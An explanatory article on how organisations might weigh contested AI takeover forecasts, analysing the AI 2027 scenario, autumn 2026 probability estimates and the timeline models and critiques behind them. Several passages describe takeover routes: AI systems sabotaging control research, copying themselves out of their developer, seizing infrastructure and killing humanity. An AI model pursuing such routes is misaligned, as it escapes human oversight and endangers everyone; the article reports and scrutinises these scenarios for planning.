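# How to weigh contested, non-peer-reviewed AI takeover forecasts in organisational decisions

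## The forecasts in dispute and the terms of the argument

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. Writers on computing have worried about it since the 1950s. In the past two years, well-known researchers have begun to put dates and probabilities on it, and some of the dates are near. Most of these predictions appear without journal peer review, on websites, in blog posts and podcasts, or in institute reports. Many scientists say they lack any scientific grounding, but they still reach the people who run organisations.

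A ministry might be about to approve a ten-year plan for its staff, buildings and computer systems when an adviser notes that a board member at a leading AI company puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10%. If that estimate is even roughly right, much of the plan is irrelevant. If it is baseless, abandoning the plan would waste money and make the ministry look foolish. Nobody on the staff can check the estimate, and the outside experts disagree. A company's board faces the same problem when someone raises such a forecast before a vote on a long lease or on a contract that ties the firm to one AI supplier.

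Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that if the risk were an alien arrival by 2030 or another giant pandemic, "we'd put some time into planning for it". He said that talk of super-AI instead sets off an "immune reaction" because "it sounds like science fiction".

### Terms

A *forecast* is a statement about the future with a probability or a date attached, so that someone can later score it. "There is a 35% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028" is a forecast. A *scenario* is a detailed account of one possible future, written to show how events could unfold. Flood planners use both. They estimate the yearly chance that a river overflows its banks, and they also write exercises in which it overflows at three in the morning on a public holiday. The exercise is useful even though nobody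 expects the flood to come at that exact time.

A *timeline* is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date of a stated AI milestone. When people say that someone "has a 2029 timeline", they usually mean that the median is 2029, with half the probability before and half after. The date depends heavily on the milestone, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two. A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

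A *fast takeoff* is a move from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, or superintelligence, within months or a few years. For example, takeoff would be fast if AI matched human programmers one spring and outperformed all humans at every task by the next, but not if that took twenty years. A fast takeoff would not necessarily lead to a takeover, because superintelligence could arrive quickly and still do as people ask. A takeover could also follow decades of gradual progress.

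Even "when?" has several answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates six dates that people run together:

- an AI system reaches a given capability
- AI has some impact on the physical world
- human decisions can no longer change the course of events
- AI research proceeds with humans out of the loop
- AIs are visibly in charge
- everyone is dead

The third and fifth of these could be years apart, and a ministry that waited for a visible takeover would act too late.

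### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) brought this debate to the public with *AI 2027*, a scenario published as a website on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland tops the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at the RAND research institute, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them engaging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people, and published the models behind the scenario's dates as separate supplements.

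The plot follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Lifland retold it in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk research. Through 2026, AI mainly gets better at coding and begins to speed up AI research. In early 2027, it is close to fully automating coding, and China steals the leading model. Over the rest of that year, the AI improves itself, each round making the next one quicker, and reaches superintelligence. Staff then notice signs that the systems have their own goals and are sabotaging research meant to control them. Someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. With China only a few months behind, a committee of officials and company people votes on whether to keep racing or slow down.

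From this point the story has two possible endings. In the "race" ending, the AIs design successors that share their goals, spread through the company and the government, and direct a huge build-up of robots in 2028. By 2030 they control practically everything, and they kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses for a few months and changes to a safer way of building AI. Its systems turn out to act in people's interests, although nobody had time to verify this.

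The authors thought the race ending was more likely. According to Lifland, they wrote the other ending partly to show what success would look like and partly to avoid seeming more certain of disaster than they were. They also tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but could not come up with one that seemed realistic.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal in *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy", and that the text was not a recommendation. But a story this detailed cannot be likely as a whole. Lifland told AXRP that the team aimed for its best guess on the large questions, such as timing and government involvement, and then had to fill in specifics that it thought improbable. He recalled giving the AIs' particular goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

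Choosing the likeliest event at every step would not have fixed this. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the likeliest outcome for each month will never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

The year in the title has caused the most trouble. In a note added in November 2025, the authors said that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spreads the remaining 45% over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, because only 45% of the probability falls before that year. Alexander had given a similar caveat at launch, when he subtitled his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*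 "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

### The takeover forecasts of autumn 2026

The next forecasts came from individuals and were much closer to plain numbers. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces their start to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI do what people intend), responded with his own estimate, which Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving followed in October with an essay for *Time*, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

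Paul Christiano gave the number in the ministry's file. He heads the Alignment Research Center, used to run AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and then, on 16 November, as a private citizen in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The same month, another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, posted a figure, which Wennerberg (2026) quotes word for word in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

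| Forecaster | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | ten years | none stated | more than 10% |
| Irving | "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI | none stated | none stated | about 50% |
| Shlegeris | AI misalignment ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war | one year | none stated | "maybe 20%" |
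| Christiano, podcast | AIs take over or disempower humanity | one year | none stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Christiano, podcast | the same | one year | developers go full speed without precautions that would slow them much | "significantly more than a 10% risk" |
| Christiano, Toronto | AI takeover | none in the quoted remark | the most rapid development possible | "something like a coin flip" |

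Almost no two rows describe the same event. Shlegeris's 20% is double Christiano's 10%, but it also includes deaths in a war over AI that no AI wins, so the two men may disagree less than they appear to. Christiano was choosing between orders of magnitude, so entering his estimate in a spreadsheet as 10.0% would add precision he did not offer.

Press reports can also drop a forecast's conditions or attribute it to the wrong person. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, applied the coin-flip odds to "the next year or so", while EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) applied them to three years, if the companies take no proactive steps. Wilkins also attributed the "maybe 20 percent" sentence to Christiano, apparently by mistake, since Wennerberg had quoted it as Shlegeris's five days earlier. An adviser working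 from press cuttings could easily have told the minister that Christiano's one-year figure was 20%, or that it was 50%.

Other statements from those months are easy to mistake for takeover probabilities. According to Franzen, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. That is a narrower event than control over human affairs, and "could potentially" is not a probability. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. It also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Lifland and colleagues thought this would put humanity in an extremely bad position, but the headline forecast is about when such AI will arrive. Mowshowitz called a loss of control in 2027 realistic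 "although unlikely", without elaborating.

### Five links

Behind most of these numbers is the same chain of claims. AI automates AI research. Progress then accelerates to superintelligence. The resulting systems have goals that conflict with ours. They are able to take control. Nobody stops them. The probability of a takeover by this route is the product of the five, provided that each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have already come true:

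P(takeover) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Small differences compound. Someone who gives every link 80% arrives at 33%, and someone who gives every link 60% arrives at 8%.

Few forecasters publish all five numbers, but readers can sometimes work out the combined probability of several links. Christiano told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. If a takeover within that year would need superintelligence first, a 10% risk of takeover implies a probability of at least 30% for the last three links combined (0.10 ÷ 1/3 = 0.30). Christiano did not give the 30% figure himself, but it is more useful to debate than the 10% because it separates his view of how fast AI is moving from his view of what happens afterwards.

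Each link needs its own kind of evidence. The companies hold most of the evidence on the automation of AI research. It covers how much of the work AI does, how long a task it can finish alone and, most importantly, whether models now improve faster than they would have without AI's help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an assessment of that automation at Anthropic in November 2026, which prompted many of that month's revisions.

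As Tadepalli (2026) pointed out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, that assessment does not settle whether superintelligence would follow. People with long timelines often accept that AI research may be automated, but they doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that beats experts in every field, because outside bottlenecks, such as collecting data in those fields, may slow progress. Persuading them would require evidence of how much faster models improve when research labour grows but computing power does not, and of how far skill at AI research carries over to work such as medicine or running a factory. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cite the board game Go as a precedent. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals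 to never losing one against the strongest.

The same essay also argues that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals and that these are very likely to be the wrong ones. Experiments can test parts of this, for instance by checking whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. Incidents outside the laboratory and arguments about what training rewards are also evidence. But every model available for testing is weaker than the ones the forecasts are about.

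The abilities AIs would need to take control depend on the route. In *AI 2027*, people hand over power gradually, and the AIs strike only once robots have made them self-sufficient. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's quicker route, in which a rogue group of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government. Hacking tests, persuasion tests and war games are relevant to both routes. For the slower one, a planner would also want engineers' estimates of how long power stations and chip factories could run without people.

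Whether anyone would stop them depends on institutions. Christiano thinks the companies' security is too weak to prevent theft, which would put them at a disadvantage if they slowed down, since a rival could steal the work and carry on. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Security audits can test such claims, and emergency exercises can show how quickly a government would notice and respond. This is also the link that readers of a forecast can change, and the ministry with the ten-year plan has a small influence on p₅. Bensinger and colleagues, who expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, hold that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it.

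### How the forecasts reach officials

The invented ministry faces a real problem. Axios' *First look* (2026) notes that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo (Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). When Vance later spoke with Douthat, he said he had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on".

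Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, followed the AI 2027 scenario closely enough to be annoyed when one of its authors moved his forecast dates later. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up a book in Congress that argued superhuman AI would kill everyone, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the book's first anniversary.

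Military and defence publications have also taken up the subject. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, recalls that strategists could until recently laugh as "AI futurists were escorted out of the room". It adds that AI researchers and the defence community now urge policymakers to take the prospect very seriously. On 19 November 2026, the trade publication Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), with a headline stating that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year.

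Some forecasts come with recommendations. Three days after the AI Futures Project's November update, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and told colleagues in AI safety to change their work accordingly. He wrote that most of the non-technical people among them were pursuing plans unlikely to pay off within six to twelve months. He wanted them to press the AI companies, or California's government, for a pause or a sharp slowdown within that period.

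## How a takeover forecast is made

The AI Futures Project publishes its models, its code and its authors' guesses, so outsiders can follow its forecasts step by step. The models cover only the automation of AI research and the acceleration to superintelligence, the first two of the five links, and they produce dates rather than a probability of takeover.

The team has rebuilt the models several times since April 2025, but the procedure has stayed much the same. The forecasters take a rising quantity, choose a curve to extend it, decide what level counts as the milestone and see when the curve reaches that level. A computer repeats the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from ranges the forecasters chose, which gives a distribution of dates. Each forecaster then adjusts that distribution by judgement.

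### Extending the trend in task length

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement behind the dates in *AI 2027*, forecasts when a *superhuman coder* will arrive. A company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods starts from METR's measurements of AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 on. The faster rate was based on few data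 points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

Jurkovic and Lifland also had to choose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose six weeks of work, while Lifland chose ten years, partly to allow for the difference between METR's test tasks and real ones. They then estimated how the horizon would grow. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant (exponential growth), a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (one kind of *superexponential* growth), and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic gave the same three possibilities 50%, 40% and 10%.

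A simplified case shows how much depends on the shape. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today and the target is 2,000 hours, a working year. That takes about 11 doublings, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. At four months each, they take 44 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the sum is 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on, and n doublings take

T = 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

For 11 doublings, T is about 27 months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and T approaches 40 months, so any target, however large, takes less than 40 months.

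| Target | Doublings | Constant 4 months | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 11 | 44 months | 27 months | 74 months |
| 10 working years | 14.3 | 57 months | 31 months | 116 months |
| 1,200 working years | 21.2 | 85 months | 36 months | 262 months |

The last row uses 1,200 years because that was the top of Lifland's 80% range for the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The effect is just as strong with the two forecasters' actual inputs. Their central targets differ by a factor of 80, which puts their dates 28 months apart if every doubling takes 4.5 months, but less than 8 months apart if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

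The starting horizon is also disputed, because it depends on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at around 20 times METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found an error in the other direction: at 80% success, estimates derived from benchmark scores were 33 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times Google's. A twentyfold difference is about 4.3 doublings, which moves the date in the one-year example by 17 months if the doubling time is constant. If the doubling time shrinks, a starting horizon 20 times longer brings the date forward by about 7 months, and one 20 times shorter delays it by less than 5.

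After extending the trend, Lifland and Jurkovic added about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models in-house than they sell. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development, which bends even the "exponential" curve upwards.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to a second, more elaborate model. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems from METR on which the best AI then scored about 0.6. The forecasters estimated that the best human would score 1.5. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, guessing that scores would level off at about 2.0. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

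They then listed what an AI with that score would still lack, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at 2024's pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or other feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
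| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The central estimates add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. Lifland and Jurkovic had reasonable data for the month-long tasks and for speed and cost, but estimated the rest much less rigorously. FutureSearch called the method "clever" in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, but its own judgements gave a median of January 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

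The simulation shortened these waits by assuming that partly capable AI would already be speeding up research. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. Halfway to that point, the multiplier should have been about 1.9, but a bug in the code made it about 3.1. The bug moved the model's median by roughly nine months, and the authors disclosed it in December 2025.

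Lifland's median was August 2027 using the time-horizon model and December 2028 using the benchmarks-and-gaps model. His own forecast, after he accounted for factors outside both models, was 2030. Someone who quotes "the AI 2027 forecast" could mean any of these three dates.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs under the pseudonym titotal went through the code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). Much of the critique concerned the assumption that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from,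 and pointed out that Lifland and Jurkovic had not explained why they chose 10% or given that number any uncertainty.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary. He still thought growth would probably bend upwards at long horizons, because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. That is a reason to expect some bend eventually, but not to prefer 10% to 5% or 15%, which give about 34 and 22 months respectively in the one-year example.

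titotal also reported an experiment by a Reddit user, who reset the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's median for a superhuman coder was still 2035, and the likeliest date was the middle of 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that something was wrong, but answered that nobody had designed the model for such a start. The superexponential effects should begin only once AI can do tasks lasting minutes, and a rule to that effect would fix it. It would fix the absurd case, but the table above shows the same insensitivity with ordinary numbers.

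The fit to past data was poor too. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the boost from AI tools was 3–30%. titotal then fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Using six different but defensible readings of the same data, titotal forecast superhuman coders as early as 2026, as late as 2035, or never. This is the most damaging part of the critique because it does not depend on anyone's view of AI. Eleven points are too few to show which curve is right, so forecasters have to choose between them using their own beliefs.

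Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that more validation would be good, but said it was not feasible without leaving out factors that plainly matter, such as AI speeding up AI research. They also found titotal's slower curve less plausible than their own.

The forecasters have the better case that AI scores on RE-Bench still had room to rise. titotal showed that a curve fitted without a guessed ceiling levels off almost at once, but the benchmark's reference solutions score 1.0, roughly double the level where that curve flattens. titotal was right, however, that the simulation never used the fitted curve. It used date ranges that the forecasters entered themselves, and Lifland's ran to January 2031. He said that the fit had informed his range, and agreed that the write-up should have made the adjustment clearer.

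Lifland also apologised for a chart that the team had shared widely as the forecast, although it did not come from the model. He dropped an argument about the shrinking delay between training and release after titotal showed that it pointed towards slower growth. He accepted that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model, and the team paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes.

Lifland had already revised both models in May, after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. The biggest change, which better accounted for diminishing returns to research, added 13 months to the time-horizon model's median and 8 months to the other model's. Lifland's medians became February 2029 and March 2030. He and Kokotajlo continued to defend the main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and the revised models still put the probability at roughly 25–40%. They also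 called their forecast the best available and challenged others to do better. In December 2025, they added a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### The AI Futures Model

The same month, the team replaced both models with the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025). It tracks *effective compute*, computing power multiplied by gains in software efficiency, through three stages. In the first, AI progresses to an *automated coder*, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model still uses METR's time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute this takes, but it also allows for slower growth in chips and staff.

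The second stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). This AI needs coding skill and also *research taste*, the ability to choose good directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The third stage runs from SAR to superintelligence, with TED-AI along the way.

As AIs' research taste improves, they learn more from each experiment, but good ideas also become harder to find. The speed of takeoff depends largely on which effect is stronger. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of AI's effect on research takes less time than the last, even with no extra computing power. This happened in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's inputs. In his median case, taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the one before.

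With Lifland's median inputs, the new model reached a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old time-horizon model, with shrinking doublings, had reached it in January 2027. The team broke down the five-year difference:

- about two years came from a smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated, partly because of the bug
- about one came from new parameter estimates
- about one came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff
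- about one came from counting the computing power that experiments need

So most of the change came from better modelling rather than developments in AI. The new date was still within the old model's 80% range of October 2025 to 2039. A planner using that range would have had much less to revise than one using the median.

The new model has 33 parameters, and some of them change the forecast a lot. Thomas Kwa of METR found that the parameter for whether doublings get easier could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He spent about 15 hours building an eight-parameter alternative, which he published as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

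Kwa's model drops time horizons. It assumes that if AI automates a fraction f of research tasks, people spend all their time on the rest, and research labour speeds up by 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles the speed, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Although Kwa assumed that the fraction never reaches 100% and that AI's capabilities never grow superexponentially by themselves, his median date for 99% automation was 2032.

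This weakens one objection to the forecasts, since a date in the early 2030s does not depend on the disputed curve. But Kwa still had to assume that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and that AI had automated 25–50% of research tasks by January 2026. He called these inputs "basically educated guesses" and doubted that anyone could test the model on earlier years, when there was little automation to measure.

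### Coding speed and revenue

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR has found it increasingly hard to measure the abilities that matter for AI research. The AI Futures Project had its own reason to look for something better, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more ways to set the requirement in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

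The forecasters' favourite measure is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolate the excess above 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the automated coder in May 2028.

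This calculation is simple enough for a planner to redo. The doubtful input is the figure of 2. A METR experiment had found between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4. Using 1.2 gives May 2029, and using 4 gives September 2027. The five-month doubling time also relies on staff surveys. If employees exaggerate by a constant factor, the trend may still hold, but if they are growing more enthusiastic, that accounts for part of the trend.

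For the revenue anchor, the team relates the leading company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. The team extends that relationship and guesses what revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that revenue also depends on factors such as profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

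Kokotajlo was struck that his three anchors (time horizon, uplift and revenue) gave nearly the same date. As a rough check against the scenario itself, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put real progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, later raised to about 75%, which would mean an automated coder in mid-2027. He took the agreement as some reason for confidence, though it would be a better reason if different people had set the inputs. Kokotajlo chose them for all three anchors, and the team admitted that it might have leaned subconsciously towards its existing views.

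The three authors still disagreed. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, and Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. They also settled an ambiguity in their earlier work by assuming, for all dates from then on, that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

### The forecasts of November 2026

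Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. The team responded with five simple methods and a modified version of its main model.

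| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported productivity gains exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software progress can sustain its own acceleration | sometime in 2027 |
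| Filter the AI Futures Model to match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Filtering means running the model many times, discarding every run that doesn't match the new evidence, and using the dates in the rest. If Kokotajlo's August version produced 10,000 possible futures, fewer than 400 would have reached an acceleration of 1.7 by November. The filtered forecast comes from runs like those, which used combinations of inputs the forecasters had thought unlikely. This is a legitimate way to learn from a surprise if the model's structure is right and only the inputs were wrong. If the structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match the November evidence for the wrong reasons and predict 2027 poorly. The team looked for the cause of its error but reached no firm conclusion.

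The result is sensitive to how the runs are filtered. When the team added a second filter, requiring runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later because the surviving runs had slower growth. Agreement among the six methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their errors could run in the same direction. The filtered model and the automation figures both depend on data from Anthropic, and several of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation.

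The authors used their judgement to combine all this, and forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Mowshowitz saw much the same evidence and put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Links without a model

The numbers become less reliable before the second link is complete. The AI Futures Model simulates skill at AI research in detail, but the AI Futures Project describes the model's conversion of that skill into general ability as very rough. The estimates for TED-AI and superintelligence both depend on this conversion, and Tadepalli's objection concerns the same step.

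The project relies on argument for the third link, whether the resulting systems would have goals that conflict with ours. The November update states that companies are "not on track to align a SAR", but this claim is not the output of a simulation. The fourth link, whether such systems could take control, rests mainly on the scenario and the tabletop exercises behind it. Lifland told AXRP that many people spoke of an AI takeover without "gaming out what that would actually look like", and that the team wanted to fill this gap. An exercise can reveal a move that nobody had considered. But if the AI side wins 15 of 25 games, the probability of a takeover is not therefore 60%, because the organisers chose the rules and the AI's abilities.

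The models leave out the fifth link by design. They assume that no government or company slows development much, so a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 applies only if that assumption holds. A planner who expects a serious slowdown would need to lower the figure, and the project doesn't estimate by how much. Whether anyone stops an AI takeover is largely a political question, and Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that Kokotajlo's older technical predictions mostly held up while his political ones mostly did not.

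Christiano's estimate of about 10% covers all five links, but it is not based on a curve or data series that an outsider could rerun with different inputs.

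## The objection that these forecasts lack scientific grounding

Christiano published no model with his estimate, but critics made much the same complaint about *AI 2027*, which came with several models. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle laboratory, told the *New York Times* that he was all for projections and forecasts, but that this one "doesn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence" (reprinted in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, 2025). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*.

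A critic who says that a forecast lacks scientific grounding may mean any of six things:

- nobody has a tested theory of how the predicted events would come about
- there are no similar past events to count
- no observation could prove the forecast wrong
- the numbers are more precise than the evidence allows
- the authors misuse the research they cite
- the forecasters share a community, or gain from being believed

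A forecast can lack either a theory or a record of similar cases and still be supported by the other. A car insurer has no theory of why a particular driver will crash, but it has records of many similar drivers. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can calculate roughly how often to expect it.

### The story and its mechanism

*AI 2027* describes five AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each far more capable than the last. Marcus objects that it never explains how anyone would build them. Agent-2, for example, improves by training on synthetic data, which AI itself produces. Companies already do this for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Marcus writes that nobody knows how to do it for questions such as what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy.

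This complaint is fair about the story but less fair about the forecast. The supplements describe a mechanism in which AI speeds up research by taking over research work. Marcus himself found the supplement on superhuman coding thoughtful and thought it made a decent argument that such coders could arrive by 2027. His point about synthetic data matters more for the next step, from coding and mathematics to everything else. The *Times* columnist, who expected powerful AI soon, also doubted that step, and the AI Futures Project models it only roughly.

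Marcus also tried to estimate the probability of the whole scenario. If it requires eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion.

The developments are not independent, because an AI that is excellent at research makes the next breakthrough more likely. If the first development has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the product is 0.05 × 0.5⁷, or about 1 in 2,600. That is ten million times higher than the product of eight independent 5% chances, though the inputs to both calculations are invented.

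The product is also only the chance that events follow the script on schedule, which is narrower than what a planner needs to know. Marcus accepts that a late step would push the later ones back. A takeover in 2034 by another route would contradict nearly every page of *AI 2027*, but it would still matter to a planner. One of the scenario's authors, commenting under *My AI predictions for 2027*, put the scenario's pace at roughly his 80th percentile, meaning that he gave about a one-in-five chance of events moving faster.

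Marcus's argument about readers is stronger. He compares the scenario to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people read about a politically active woman called Linda. Many judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding detail makes a story more believable even though it makes the story less probable. An official who has read about the fictional president's worries will probably overestimate how likely the scenario is, which is a reason to ask for the forecasters' probabilities before reading the story.

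### Cited research

Some critics say *AI 2027* repeatedly misreports its sources. One passage concerns *iterated distillation and amplification*, a method in which a model gets extra help with hard problems and a new model then learns to reach the same answers unaided. The scenario describes earlier "minor successes" in self-improvement for general intelligence and links to the paper *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. That paper tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and left open whether it would work on messy real tasks.

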